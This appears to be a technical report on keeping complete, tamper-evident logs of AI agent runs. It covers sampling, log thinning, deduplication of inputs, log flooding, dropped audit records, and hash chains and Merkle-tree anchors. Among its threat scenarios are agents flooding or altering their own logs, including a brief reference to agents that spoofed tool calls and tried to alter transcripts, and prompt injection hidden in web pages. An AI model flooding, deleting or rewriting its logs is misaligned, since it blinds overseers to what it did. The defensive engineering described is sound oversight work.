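The bottom row is realistic. *The Benefit of Hindsight* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports that Jaeger, a popular tracing tool, keeps 0.1% of requests by default and that some companies keep 0.001%. An engineer diagnosing a slow web page can wait for 2,302 examples, but someone investigating a deleted database probably has only one.

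Sampling works well for common behaviour. A 1% sample of 100,000 runs contains about 1,000. If a fifth of all runs use the command shell, the sample's estimate will usually be within 2.5 percentage points of that share. But an act that occurs in only one of the 100,000 runs has a 1% chance of appearing in the sample. Random sampling also fills most of its space with near-duplicates. *Gleaner* (2026) describes a benchmark system in which the most common 24.3% of paths through the software accounted for 82.3% of traces.

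Agent operators may not need to sample runs at all. OpenTelemetry suggests considering sampling at 1,000 or more traces a second, and that it may be a mistake at tens of small traces a second or fewer. The company's 200 agents write 100 records a second, so at 100 records per run they finish about one run a second. The guidance doesn't transfer directly, because agent runs aren't small. But the expense comes from the size of each run rather than the number of runs, and much of each run is repetition that a harness can remove without losing any evidence.

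### Waiting for the outcome

A typical tail-sampling policy keeps every trace with an error, every slow trace and 1% of the rest. The usual tools are poorly suited to agents, although this policy seems ideal for investigating incidents.

The sampler has to hold every record until it decides which traces to keep. By default, OpenTelemetry's own tool waits 30 seconds and holds up to 50,000 traces in memory, according to pkg.go.dev's *Tail Sampling Processor* (2026). Thirty seconds is enough for a web request, but an agent's run can take hours, so the sampler would decide based on only the first 30 seconds of the run. The operator can set a longer wait, but 50,000 runs of 400 KB each need 20 GB of memory, or about 1 TB if the records include the full input to every model call. The tool also has an optional size limit that, as a safeguard, immediately drops any trace that exceeds it, which for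 agents would discard the longest runs first.

A bigger problem is that sampling policies can easily detect errors and delays, but a harmful act by an agent may involve neither. A command that deletes the wrong table can finish quickly and report success. A useful policy for agents would have to be based on the agent's actions, such as a bulk deletion, a payment, a message to an unfamiliar address, or a second attempt after a refusal. It would still miss any kind of harm that its designer had not thought of.

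Some software applies similar rules to individual records. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for testing models, keeps the raw request and response for the first few calls to each model and for every call that fails, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*. Those records are enough to check that a test is sending what it should. The log also holds the conversation, so little is lost, but investigators can see the exact request from the middle of a successful run only if someone turned on full logging beforehand.

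*Trace Sampling 2.0* (2025) proposes keeping selected records from every trace instead of every record from selected traces. A rule selects the records, which avoids the poor odds of random record sampling. This is probably the better compromise for agents. If the harness always keeps tool calls that change something, the log will contain the deletion in the five-step example, even if the reads that led up to it are dropped.

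### Saving the detail after a trigger

Zhang and colleagues built a system called Hindsight after noticing that writing a record into a machine's own memory uses very few resources, while sending it elsewhere and storing it uses many. They called their method retroactive sampling. Every machine writes full detail about every request into a fixed block of memory, which works like a ring buffer except that it discards whole requests, starting with the least recently active. As a request moves between machines, it leaves pointers behind. When a program detects a symptom, such as an error or an unusually slow response, it fires a trigger with the request's identifier. A coordinator then follows the pointers to each machine that handled the request, and those machines send their parts to permanent storage. Everything else stays in memory until newer data replaces it.

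Hindsight was tested on a simulated system of 93 services, modelled on traces from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 1% of requests marked at random as worth keeping. It saved 99–100% of the marked requests at every load and lowered peak throughput by less than 3.5%. Head sampling at 1% saved about 1% of the marked requests. Tail sampling saved nearly all of them at 1,000 requests a second, but only 71% at 2,000 and 28% at 3,000, because overloaded software dropped parts of traces.

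In this test the program fired the trigger itself for each marked request, so the result shows that Hindsight can retrieve the right data in time, but not that a trigger can detect a problem. Other tests used real symptoms. In one, when a request waited unusually long in a queue, Hindsight also saved the ten requests before it, including one that had caused the delay. An agent operator could similarly save neighbouring runs that shared a memory file.

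A trace can't be saved if the trigger comes after the buffer has discarded it. With 100 MB of memory per machine, Hindsight saved over 90% of the wanted traces when the trigger came three seconds late, but this fell abruptly to under 20% at 6.4 seconds. With 10 MB, it saved 58% at half a second. Its default of 1 GB holds about a minute of trace data. A trace is of little use if one machine's part is missing, so the machine whose buffer covers the least time sets the limit for the whole system.

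Agents produce log data far more slowly than web services. Each of the company's 200 agents produces only 2 KB a second. By the reach formula, a 1 GB buffer on one agent's machine would hold 5.8 days of logs, or under three hours if the agent logged every input of a 100-step run in full. The method may therefore suit agents better than the services it was designed for, though Zhang and colleagues tested it only on those services. A 5.8-day buffer would still hold the record of a harmful act that a monitor flags overnight, but not of one that a customer reports three weeks later.

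Two later systems use the same idea. The Go programming language gained a flight recorder in 2025, which holds the last few seconds of a single program's activity in memory. *Flight Recorder in Go 1.25* (Amedee and Knyszek, 2025) recommends a window about twice as long as the event under investigation. Its example program saves a snapshot after the first slow response and then turns the recorder off. Anyone who copied that example into an agent's harness would have no snapshot of a second incident, even if that incident were more serious.

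VictoriaMetrics (2026), a monitoring company, has built a prototype that keeps the buffer on disk. Each machine sends a central server a 33-byte summary of each record, containing an identifier, the start and end times and a status code. The machine holds the full record for about a minute while the server selects which traces to keep. In the company's own benchmark, the prototype used 60–70% less processing power and memory than tail sampling. The summary can't show whether an agent deleted the right table, but VictoriaMetrics suggests that machines could run that kind of check locally and send only the result.

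If an agent produces 2 KB of text records a second, 20 GB of disk space would hold 116 days of them. An operator with that much space doesn't need a trigger to decide which text to keep. Retroactive sampling makes more sense for bulky material, such as screenshots, network captures and copies of an agent's working files.

### What thinned logs lose

Operators also save space by leaving out kinds of events they don't expect to need. Security researchers have tested this practice on audit logs, which record system calls, the requests programs make to an operating system to do things like open a file or a network connection. One machine can log a terabyte of system calls in a month.

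For *On the Forensic Validity of Approximated Audit Logs* (2020), Michael, Mink and colleagues reimplemented four published methods for thinning audit logs and added one of their own, LogApprox. They carried out six attacks, marked the events that followed from each break-in, and counted how many each method kept. They used three definitions of evidence. The strictest treats every dropped event as a loss, since even the timing of events could carry a hidden message. The second counts events that show information passing between programs, files and network connections. The most lenient counts only events that distinguish the attack from a program's normal behaviour.

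Under the lenient definition, one method kept all the evidence by dropping only repeated events that showed no new flow of information. Another kept 96–99% by dropping events about temporary files that no other program used. The most aggressive methods keep just enough to trace which programs and files were connected. They shrank logs by up to 93.7% but in the worst case kept only 7.3% of the evidence. LogApprox kept all the evidence while removing 65% of one large dataset and 42% of another. The lenient definition suits LogApprox, which deliberately discards normal behaviour. Under the middle definition, it kept only 36% of the evidence in its worst case.

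These percentages count events, not the questions an investigator can answer. Michael and colleagues mention an earlier team that identified an attack from a log thinned by one of the aggressive methods. They also point out that when space is short, a sparse log covering a long period may be more useful than a detailed one covering a short period. Inam, Goyal and colleagues later combined thinning methods in *FAuST* (2022) and found that certain combinations work well.

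The safest of these methods would be unsafe on an agent's transcript. It drops a program's second write to the same file if the program has read nothing new in between. That is reasonable for an audit log, which never contains what the program wrote, but a transcript does contain it. If an agent writes a harmless configuration file and then overwrites it with a dangerous one, dropping the second write removes the evidence.

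Recording the wrong kinds of events can lose more evidence than sampling does. In *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability*, Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) compared the system calls in 164 published demonstrations of attacks on the Linux kernel with the calls that seven sets of audit rules would log. The rules came from security standards, a Microsoft product and academic papers. The best set covered 15.4% of an attack's calls on average. Five of the seven recorded nothing for more than 40% of the attacks, and even the best set missed 11 attacks completely.

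The comparison used lists of calls rather than logs of live attacks, and a low percentage may overstate the problem because one informative record can outweigh fifty routine ones. That caveat doesn't apply to the attacks that left no record. A slightly longer list wouldn't have fixed the rules either, since the attacks used 146 different system calls. Logging every call with the standard Linux tool added up to 261% overhead to one common server program and produced 2.2 GiB of logs in a minute. Gandhi and colleagues' design logs every call with an average slowdown below 4%, so inefficient logging software seems to cause most of the delay, but the logs still take up storage.

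A software team describes the same kind of gap in Kubo's *We Couldn't Reconstruct What an AI Agent Did to Our Kubernetes API* (2026). The team was trying to find out whether its agent had changed the settings of a cluster, a group of machines managed by the program Kubernetes. For each request, Kubernetes can log nothing, only the metadata, the metadata and the request's content, or all of these plus the response. The team's log showed that a certain account had called the system at a certain time, but not which setting the agent had changed, or to what. Several agent tasks also shared one account, so the team couldn't tell which agent had made the call. The post promotes a commercial agent platform, but it describes Kubernetes's logging settings accurately, and metadata-only logging is a common way to save space.

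### Diagnosing agents from partial transcripts

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much missing records hinder the diagnosis of agent failures. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems. Experts marked the component responsible for each failure and the step at which the failure became unavoidable. A language model then tried to identify both from either the complete record or one with parts removed. The metadata in this experiment included the task, the agents' instructions and tools, and the system's design.

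| Records available | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Without the inputs, the model could still often name the component, but it found the step much less often. Outputs show what happened and in what order, but not what each component could see when it acted, so an investigator can't distinguish an agent that ignored a warning from one that never received it. In an older collection of 184 failures that contained only outputs, Chen and colleagues judged that developers could not reliably assign responsibility in at least 21% of cases.

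Even with the complete record, the model picked the wrong step 70% of the time, and being able to rerun the system from a suspect step raised its accuracy only to 33%. The experts often disagreed about the step before they discussed it. The experiment also used failed benchmark tasks, not harmful acts. It removed whole categories of record rather than a random share of steps, so it is better evidence for the value of keeping inputs than for any particular sampling rate.

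In Magentic-One, one of the three systems, the model found the right step for 52% of failures in the last third of a run but only 8% in the first third. Early mistakes, such as a bad plan, may not show until much later. A short buffer that saves only the moments before a visible failure would lose the part of the run that is hardest to diagnose.

*When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) suggests building traceability into the text as agents generate it, so that an investigator could work out which agent contributed what even without good logs. This might identify the agent, but it would not recover what the agent had read.

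### The cost of complete inputs

As noted earlier, full inputs are expensive to log because each one repeats the conversation so far. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) gives the formula. If each turn adds t tokens, the input at turn k contains k × t, and the inputs of an n-turn run add up to:

t + 2t + 3t + … + nt = t × n(n + 1) / 2

If each of n turns adds the same amount of text, t, a log of only the additions takes n × t of space. Saving every input whole takes (n + 1) / 2 times as much, or about 50 times as much over 100 turns, as in the earlier example. Doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the space needed for whole inputs. This growth slows once the conversation nears the largest input the model accepts, because the harness then has to shorten the conversation.

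Saving only the additions to a conversation is enough only if the earlier history never changes. *TrajectoryDB* (2026) reports that in 80% of sessions in one production system, the earlier conversation was altered, for instance by summarising it, cutting a tool result or editing a message. An investigator who joined up the additions from such a session would get an input that the model never received.

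A harness can avoid both problems by storing repeated content only once. It stores each message under a hash, a short digest computed from the message that is in practice unique to that content. For each model call, the log keeps only an ordered list of hashes, and software can rebuild the input by looking up each one. If the harness shortens a message partway through a run, the shortened version gets its own hash, which later lists use, while earlier lists still refer to the original.

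In the earlier example of a 100-step run, lists of 32-byte hashes would add 162 KB to the 400 KB of messages, for a total of 562 KB instead of 20.2 MB. The log for the company with 200 agents would then cover about 10 days instead of about 7 hours, with every input recoverable. The lists grow with the square of the run's length and would take as much space as the messages by about 250 steps, so very long runs need a more compact list.

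Measured savings are in the same range. *The Hidden Footprint* (2026) applied the technique to 70 runs of seven agent frameworks and reduced the stored data by a factor of 4.8 to 32.7. Checks confirmed that the software could restore the contents of all 310 files. UK AISI reports that logs of typical agent tests became about ten times smaller, partly through better compression, and that logs of longer tasks shrank even more. The tracing company Laminar advertises a factor of 20 in Robert (2026), *How Laminar compresses agent traces by 20x*, but the same post gives a factor of 5 to 10 for realistic long-running agents.

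Since this saves so much without losing anything, operators should probably do it before they consider sampling. However, a clean-up rule must then keep each message for as long as any surviving input refers to it, because deleting one message could damage many inputs.

Removing partial overlaps could save more, but it can easily discard evidence. *TraceLite* (2026) found that 41.75% of the tool results in coding agents' runs overlapped with another result in the same run. Its method shortens the model's input by removing the overlap and discarding what the agent had read before it started to edit code. This may be a good way to save tokens, but discarding that earlier reading from a log would delete the material on which the agent based its edits.

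### What a shortened tool result loses

Tool results are often the largest items in a transcript, so software cuts them first. The consequences depend on whether the harness shortened a result before the model read it or the logging system shortened it afterwards.

If the harness shortened a conversation before sending it to the model, the shortened version is the correct record of what the model saw. UK AISI's *Compaction* lists several ways to shorten a conversation, such as clearing old tool results and reasoning, trimming the history to a set percentage, or replacing it with a summary. An investigator needs the shortened version to explain what the model did next, and the original to find out what had been removed. For example, if an agent deletes a folder after a summary has dropped the user's request to leave it alone, the investigator can find the cause only by comparing the two versions.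 A summary can also contain mistakes, and without the original, the investigator might attribute them to a user or a tool.

When the log is shortened but the model's input is not, the investigator sees less than the model did. Suppose an agent reads a 200 KB web page and the log keeps only the first 2 KB. If an attacker has hidden an instruction at a random point on the page, the log has about a 1% chance of containing it. Otherwise, the transcript would show an ordinary page followed by an action with no apparent cause. Cutting long command outputs this way can also lose the error message, which often comes at the end.

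If an operator can't keep all of a long tool result, the log should at least record its full length, where it was cut and a hash of the whole. The length and the position of the cut show that something is missing. An investigator who obtains a copy elsewhere, perhaps from the website's owner, can use the hash to check that the copy is exactly what the tool returned, but can't use it to recover a page that nobody else kept.

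## Keeping a flood of records from displacing evidence

When agents suddenly write far more records than usual, the operator can lose evidence because the new records take up storage space or processing capacity that other records needed. This loss, called displacement, happens without a decision by the operator, whereas an operator that samples runs or shortens tool results chooses what to give up.

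Floods of records are often accidental, as when an agent retries a failing step thousands of times or starts dozens of subagents that each write their own records. Someone may also flood a log deliberately to remove earlier records or hide current activity. The log loses the same records either way, so most defences work regardless of motive.

A flood of records can fill storage, after which new records overwrite old ones. If records arrive faster than the collector (the program that gathers them and writes them to storage) can handle, it drops some. Even if the log keeps everything, the few important records can be hard to find among millions of others. More disk space delays overwriting, but it doesn't help a slow collector keep up, and it leaves investigators more to search.

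### Overwriting, with and without quotas

Each of the company's 200 agents normally writes 2 KB a second, so the shared 500 GB log holds 14.5 days of records. If one agent gets stuck and writes at 100 times its normal rate, the agents together write as much as 299 normal ones. After 9.7 days at that rate, the log holds only those 9.7 days of records. If someone stops the agent after one day, the company loses about half a day of history, so one runaway agent displaces little of the history in a large shared log.

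If all 200 agents write at 20 times their normal rate, perhaps because each has started 19 subagents, the log reaches back only about 17 hours. Each hour at that rate overwrites 20 hours of ordinary records. If the flood started at six on a Friday evening, it would overwrite all earlier records by noon on Saturday.

The company could give each agent an equal quota of 2.5 GB. A runaway agent could then overwrite only its own records, and the other 199 would keep their 14.5 days of records. But the runaway agent's quota would last about 3.5 hours, whereas in the shared log its records would have lasted 9.7 days. Quotas therefore preserve the other agents' records but shorten the history of the agent that investigators are most likely to ask about. They don't help when every agent floods, because each quota then lasts the same 17 hours. The operator also has to count subagents' records against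 the parent's quota, or an agent gains another 2.5 GB each time it starts a subagent.

Reserving space for records of consequential acts offsets some of this. Suppose one record in 50 describes an act that changes something, such as a deletion or a payment, and the company reserves 50 GB for those records. At normal rates the reserve would reach back 72 days, and the remaining 450 GB would cover about 13 days of everything else. An agent that reads the same file over and over would add nothing to the reserve, but nearly all the records from an agent stuck in a loop of deletions would go there. At 100 times its normal rate, that agent would cut the reserve's reach from 72 days to about 2.8, so the reserve also needs a quota for each agent. As with tail sampling, somebody also has to decide beforehand which acts count as consequential.

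When an agent stuck in a loop floods the log, most of the records are repeats, so storing each piece of text only once works well. If each repeat took up 100 bytes instead of 4 KB, the runaway agent would write 5 KB a second instead of 200 KB, and its 2.5 GB quota would last 5.8 days instead of 3.5 hours. The saving is smaller when the records differ.

### Too many records to read

The runaway agent writes 4.3 million records a day. Reading one day's output at one record per second would take about 50 days without a break, and the shared log would overwrite its oldest records long before then. Evidence that is hard to find among these records can therefore be overwritten before investigators reach it.

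Investigators search and filter large logs instead of reading them in full, so they can miss evidence they didn't think to look for. Reserved space also reduces this risk. If the agent gets stuck in a loop of reads, it still adds only its usual 860 or so entries a day to the reserve, few enough for a person to read in an afternoon.

Software can also condense a log for its readers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of security measures that federal agencies use. The catalogue requires that condensing a log for analysis not change the original content or time order of the records. A harness that replaced 10,000 repeated calls with a single line would break that rule unless it also kept the originals.

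### When the collector falls behind

Dropped records are mostly a problem in logs of system calls, which programs make at far higher rates than agents make tool calls. The kernel, the core of the operating system, puts a record of each call into a buffer in memory, and a collector moves the records to disk or sends them over the network. If the buffer fills up, some audit tools discard new records, and others overwrite records that the collector hasn't read yet. *WOOTdroid* (2026), a paper on tracing Android phones, points out that this overwriting is silent. A single missing record of a network connection can prevent investigators from linking a suspicious download to its source or destination.

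*Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) studies the "super producer" threat, in which a program with no special privileges generates a very large number of records in a short time. Most audit tools, including six of the seven the paper classifies, give the collector a limited share of the machine and drop the records it can't process. Others give the collector more resources, which slows down every other program. The paper calls the latter approach "pro-integrity", although it protects the completeness of the log rather than its integrity.

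They ran a program that generated system calls at a controlled rate, on virtual and physical machines with one to 32 processor cores. They tested three widely used tools and their own tool, NODROP. The table gives the share of records each tool dropped.

| Audit tool | One core | 32 cores | 32 cores, largest possible buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sysdig | 31–33% | 98.5–98.9% | 86–88% |
| LTTng | None | 60–72% | 50–52% |
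| Linux Audit | Nearly all | Nearly all | Over 99% |
| NODROP | None | None | Not tested |

The paper's introduction reports a loss of up to 90%, which is lower than its measurements for Sysdig. Losses for Sysdig and LTTng grew with the number of cores, probably because more cores generate more records while a single thread has to collect them all. A larger buffer only takes longer to fill, and enlarging Sysdig's buffer from 8 MB to 768 MB also slowed the test program by 35%. The method that Jiang and colleagues tried for reducing the number of records before storage was too slow. It could process 2,000 records a second on each core, and a super producer can easily generate 100,000.

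In a second test, the researchers ran two websites on one server, kept one of them very busy and broke into the other. Sysdig and Linux Audit recorded nothing about the intruder's connection in all 120 attempts, and LTTng recorded nothing in 107 of 120. Limiting each website's share of the processor barely changed the result, because the busy site stayed within its limit and still overloaded the collector that both sites shared.

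Tools that never drop records can slow down other programs instead. The researchers modified Sysdig to pause whichever program was running when the buffer filled up. The modified version lost no records, but in the worst case it cut the other website's performance by 83.7%, even though that site had its own guaranteed share of the processor.

### Making each program pay for its own records

NODROP avoids this choice by not using a shared collector. Each thread, a strand of work inside a program, has its own buffer. When a thread makes a system call, the kernel carries it out and adds a record to that thread's buffer. When the buffer fills or the thread ends, NODROP pauses the thread and runs a small piece of code inside the program's memory. This code writes out the records using the program's share of processor time, and then the thread resumes. A program that generates a flood of records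 slows itself down, but it can't displace other programs' records or use up their processor time.

In the test with two websites, NODROP recorded the intruder's connection every time. Across eight hardware configurations, it added an average of 6.58% to the running time of ordinary applications, and Sysdig added more. Three popular web applications lost an average of 4% of their performance, regardless of how much the super producer wrote. Some workloads slowed down more than average. For example, a benchmark that imitates a mail server, and so handles many small files, ran 14–34% slower.

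NODROP may record every call without keeping everything the program read or wrote, because, like Sysdig, it cuts any value longer than 80 bytes. It also does not prevent older records from being overwritten, and a collector that drops no records fills the disk faster than one that drops most of them.

### Later tests and criticism

Other researchers have since confirmed that audit tools lose records under load, but they disagree about the details and the remedy. Sekar, Kimm and Aich found in *eAudit* that Sysdig lost over 95% of records in the worst case on a 12-core machine. CamFlow lost about 66% in one test, on a machine with only two cores. It was the only existing tool that Jiang and colleagues classed as adding resources instead of dropping records, but they had tested their own adaptation of its design, not CamFlow itself.

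Jiang and colleagues found that Linux Audit dropped nearly all records, while Sekar and colleagues found that it dropped none and instead slowed programs to between a fifth and an eighth of their normal speed. Sekar's team used lighter, single-threaded tests and the best settings they could find, which may explain the difference. Operators can't safely assume either result and should test the tool on their own machines.

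Sekar and colleagues also cast doubt on whether audit tools need to isolate programs from each other. Their tool, eAudit, still has a shared collector, but it writes much smaller records (17 bytes on average, against 175 for Sysdig and 850 for Linux Audit) and passes them on in batches. It lost no records at about 17 million system calls a second on 12 cores, which suggests that much of the loss came from inefficient software. Sekar and colleagues acknowledge that machines with more cores may need further changes. Even a fast collector has a limit, and isolation keeps a program that exceeds it from displacing other programs' records.

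Critics of NODROP mainly raise practical objections. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, object that it needs a memory-protection feature of Intel processors, and that such hardware-based designs slow machines down considerably under heavy load. Jiang and colleagues had noted that other manufacturers' processors have similar features. *No Provenance Left Behind* (2025) accepts that NODROP achieves completeness, but objects that, as a separate audit system, it can't protect the tools organisations already use. None of these papers disputes the basic finding, and Zhao and colleagues measured losses of 31–98% in the other loggers they tested under heavy load.

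All of this research concerns ordinary servers. An agent's transcript is much less likely to lose records this way, because the company's 200 agents together write only 100 records a second. The system-call log on a coding agent's machine is more exposed, even when the agent is working as intended. Sekar and colleagues found that two security tools, Tracee and Tetragon, lost a significant share of records while a machine compiled the Linux kernel, a normal task for a coding agent. Sysdig lost almost none in the same test.

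It is unclear whether any publicly documented agent incident has involved deliberate log flooding. The spoofed tool calls in the Hugging Face incident created false records rather than too many records. The case for defending agent logs against deliberate flooding therefore rests on laboratory tests and the fact that a disk can hold only so many records. Unintentional floods are enough to justify most of the same precautions.

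### Making the agent wait

NODROP's principle should slow agents less than it slows web servers. A harness can record each tool call and wait until the record is safely on disk before making the call. If every write takes 10 milliseconds, an agent that writes 30 records a minute spends 0.5% of its time waiting. A runaway agent that would otherwise write 3,000 records a minute spends a third of its time waiting and writes only 2,000.

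NODROP adds its record after the kernel has carried out the call, and the record then stays in memory until the buffer fills. If an agent's command crashes the machine, a harness that worked this way would lose the record of that command. A harness that saves the record before running the command would at least preserve what the agent was about to do, though not the result.

Each agent also needs its own queue. If all 200 shared one queue for the disk, a runaway agent would delay the other 199, much as the modified Sysdig delayed the second website. Even with separate queues, agents that wait for storage stop working when it fails. NIST lists a similar measure for network traffic, which a system can delay or reject once the volume exceeds what its log can hold.

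### Sending records elsewhere

NIST recommends moving logs to a separate system to gain capacity and to protect them if an intruder takes over the original machine. Records are at risk until they leave that machine. Mishra and Sekar, in *Sealing the Window*, found that eAudit typically held records for about seven seconds on an idle machine while it waited to fill a batch. Their improved version, WinSeal, sends records to a remote server that lets machines add to their logs but not delete from them. With WinSeal, records typically left the machine within 0.7 to 5 milliseconds, and total overhead averaged 9.5%.

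Those figures assume a reliable network. Mishra and Sekar warn that interruptions of less than a second can make records pile up on the machine. Forwarding also sends the flood to the remote store along with the evidence. If all 200 agents wrote at 20 times their normal rate, they would send 8 MB a second, and a remote store of 500 GB would start to overwrite its oldest records after the same 17 hours. The remote store helps against overwriting only if it is larger than the local one or divides its space differently.

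### Knowing that records are missing

A count of dropped records, such as the one Linux Audit keeps, takes very few resources to maintain and stops an investigator from mistaking a gap in the log for a quiet period. It shows how many records are missing but not when they disappeared or which agent produced them.

Sequence numbers can show where records are missing if the software assigns them early enough. If the collector numbers only the records it receives, the sequence will have no gaps, no matter how many records it missed. WinSeal numbers records in the kernel as they are created. A harness could do the same for each agent separately, so that a jump from record 4,102 to record 9,877 would show that 5,774 of that agent's records are missing.

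Operators also need to know about a flood while it is happening. NIST suggests a warning when a log reaches a set percentage of its capacity, and lets each organisation choose the percentage. This warning doesn't work for a ring buffer, which stays full after its first few days. A better warning would depend on how fast agents are writing, or on how far back the log still reaches.

The company would need to monitor both each agent's logging rate and the total. If one agent writes at 100 times its normal rate, the total rises by only about half, which could look like a busy day. If all the agents write at 20 times their normal rate, an alarm set for any single agent reaching 50 times its normal rate won't trigger, even though new records will displace the log's whole history within a day.

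Jiang and colleagues argue against fixed thresholds because normal load varies too much. They object to thresholds that automatically hold a program back, because a bad setting interrupts legitimate work. A threshold that only raises an alarm does less harm, since a false alarm just takes up someone's attention. But if nobody reads the alarm until morning, a quota that lasts 3.5 hours will already have run out, so the alarm should also make the system copy the agent's 2.5 GB of records somewhere safe.

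### Stopping when logging fails

If logging fails, the operator has to choose between letting the agent run unrecorded and stopping it. NIST requires an alert but lets the organisation decide what else to do, such as overwriting the oldest records, no longer generating new ones or shutting the system down. A stricter optional control requires a full or partial shutdown, or a reduced mode of operation, unless another way of logging is available. NIST's minor update to its control catalogue in August 2025 did not change these logging controls.

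Stopping the agent completely when logging fails guarantees that it does nothing unrecorded, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it in a worse state than if it had finished. Anyone who can fill the log can also halt the company's agents. A reduced mode is probably better for most agents. The harness would let the agent read but block any call that changes something until logging works again. It would also have to block requests to outside websites, since an agent can leak data without changing anything.

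The alternative log that NIST describes can be much simpler than the main one. A harness could keep a file on the agent's own machine that records the time of each tool call, the tool's name and a hash of the arguments. At 100 bytes per record, 1 GB would last one agent 231 days at its normal rate, and 2.3 days at 100 times that rate.

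## Making alteration and deletion detectable

Quotas and separate queues help a record reach storage, but anyone with write access to that storage could still change or delete it. A tamper-evident log lets a reviewer detect such changes afterwards, though it doesn't necessarily prevent them. Few agent operators seem to have one. In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) surveyed the documentation of eleven tools for tracing agents and found that none made stored traces tamper-evident.

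### A chain of four records

Any change to a record changes its hash, the short digest described earlier. The usual hash function, SHA-256, produces a 32-byte hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. In a hash chain, each record includes the hash of the record before it, so every hash depends on all the earlier records.

In a toy hash chain that can be checked by hand, each record's text gets a number. Adding the previous record's hash, multiplying the sum by 7 and keeping the last two digits gives the record's hash. The first record has no predecessor, so its previous hash is 00.

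| Record | Text | Number | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the support ticket | 15 | 00 | 05 |
| 2 | Delete the customer table | 42 | 05 | 29 |
| 3 | Email the customer | 23 | 29 | 64 |
| 4 | Close the ticket | 8 | 64 | 04 |

Suppose somebody changes record 2 to "Read the customer table", which has the number 43. Its hash becomes 36 (7 × 48 = 336), but record 3 still contains the old hash, 29, so a reviewer can see that something is wrong. But the calculation involves no secret, so the same person could also have recomputed all the later hashes, producing a consistent chain that ends in 47 instead of 04.

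Now suppose somebody deletes record 4 instead. Records 1 to 3 still match each other, and the chain ends in 64, so the log looks exactly as it would if the agent had never closed the ticket. *BioFirewall* (2026), a design for screening agents that work on genome design, points out that every beginning of a valid chain is also a valid chain.

A reviewer needs information from outside the log to detect the cut. Knowing that there should be four records is enough for that, but it wouldn't expose the rewritten chain, which also has four. An anchor exposes both. It is a short cryptographic summary of the log, stored with a party that the log's keeper does not control. Here, it would show that the log has four records and ends in 04. The anchor also has to be recent, because one made after record 3 would match the shortened log.

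Tests of hash chains can miss their weakness at the end of the log. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a keyed chain detected all 500 trial alterations, but none of the five kinds of alteration removed the end of the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events, including the last event. The chain alone caught nine out of ten. It missed changes to the last event because no later record contained that event's hash.

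### Keys that the software erases

Mixing a secret key into each hash produces a tag, and people without the key can't recompute the chain. But the logging software needs the key to write new records, so an intruder who takes over the machine can probably get it.

In 1999, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published a method for detecting tampering with earlier log records. The logging software and an auditor start with the same key, K1. The software tags record 1 with K1, computes K2 as a one-way function of K1, and erases K1. It then does the same with K2 for record 2, and so on. An intruder who arrives after record 4 finds only K5. Because nobody can work backwards from K5 to K4, the intruder can't forge tags for the first four records, a property called forward security. The auditor, who has kept K1 somewhere else, can recompute every key and check the tags.

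Forward security protects only records from before the break-in, because the intruder can use K5, the key in use at that point, to tag false records from then on. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept the same limit for their own system. Forward security also does not protect against a harness that was untrustworthy from the start, since such a harness had the first key, K1.

Some forward-secure systems can reveal that the end of a log has been deleted, even without an outside anchor. Nitro, the 2025 logging system by Zhao and colleagues, keeps a single running tag that covers all records and overwrites it with each new record. An attacker who deletes the latest records would need the older tag that matched the shortened log, but Nitro has already overwritten it. An earlier system, KennyLoggings, stored each tag unencrypted beside its record, so an attacker could still use an older tag and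 a reviewer could miss the deletion. Nitro also occasionally encrypts and saves a tag to help an auditor find where the damage begins.

Whether or not the log uses keys, a reviewer needs a reference to check its length against. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) describes a checkpoint that authenticates the latest hash and the number of records. If the reviewer has kept a checkpoint, a log with fewer records than the checkpoint's count fails the comparison.

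### Short proofs from a tree of hashes

A reviewer has to go through the whole chain to check it. That takes a long time with millions of records, and an operator may not want to hand over other customers' data to prove something about one tool call.

A Merkle tree solves both problems. The software hashes each record, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash, the root, remains. With four records, it combines the hashes of records 1 and 2 into A, those of records 3 and 4 into B, and then A and B into the root. To prove that record 3 belongs to the log without revealing the contents of the other three records, the operator supplies record 3, the hash of record 4, and A. The reviewer hashes record 3, combines that hash with the hash of record 4 to get B, then combines A and B and compares the result with an anchored copy of the root.

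Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof. A tree of 10,000 records has 14 levels, since 2^14 is 16,384, so a proof takes 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports the same size for PunkGo, a system for recording agents on people's own computers. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach, who developed tree-based logs in 2009, needed 3 KB of proof for a log of 80 million events.

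Trees can also prove that today's log begins with the same records as last week's. An auditor who kept last week's root, which is only 32 bytes, can use this proof to check that nobody has changed or removed any of those records.

An operator could still keep two versions of a log, each valid on its own, and show them to different reviewers. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, neither the chain nor the tree detected this, but comparison with anchored roots exposed all ten forked logs. Another defence, originally proposed for the public logs of website certificates, is to have several independent witnesses sign each root before anyone accepts it.

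### Where to keep the anchor

Where to anchor a log depends on who might later dispute it. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits. Two companies that have agreed on a neutral party can send their roots to a timestamping service or a public log. A public blockchain makes sense mainly when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed on a neutral party.

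*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) also proposes blockchain anchors, partly because agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to alter transcripts. The paper presents a design without measurements, but it notes that outsiders still have to trust an operator that runs its own append-only log, even though such a log may be tamper-evident.

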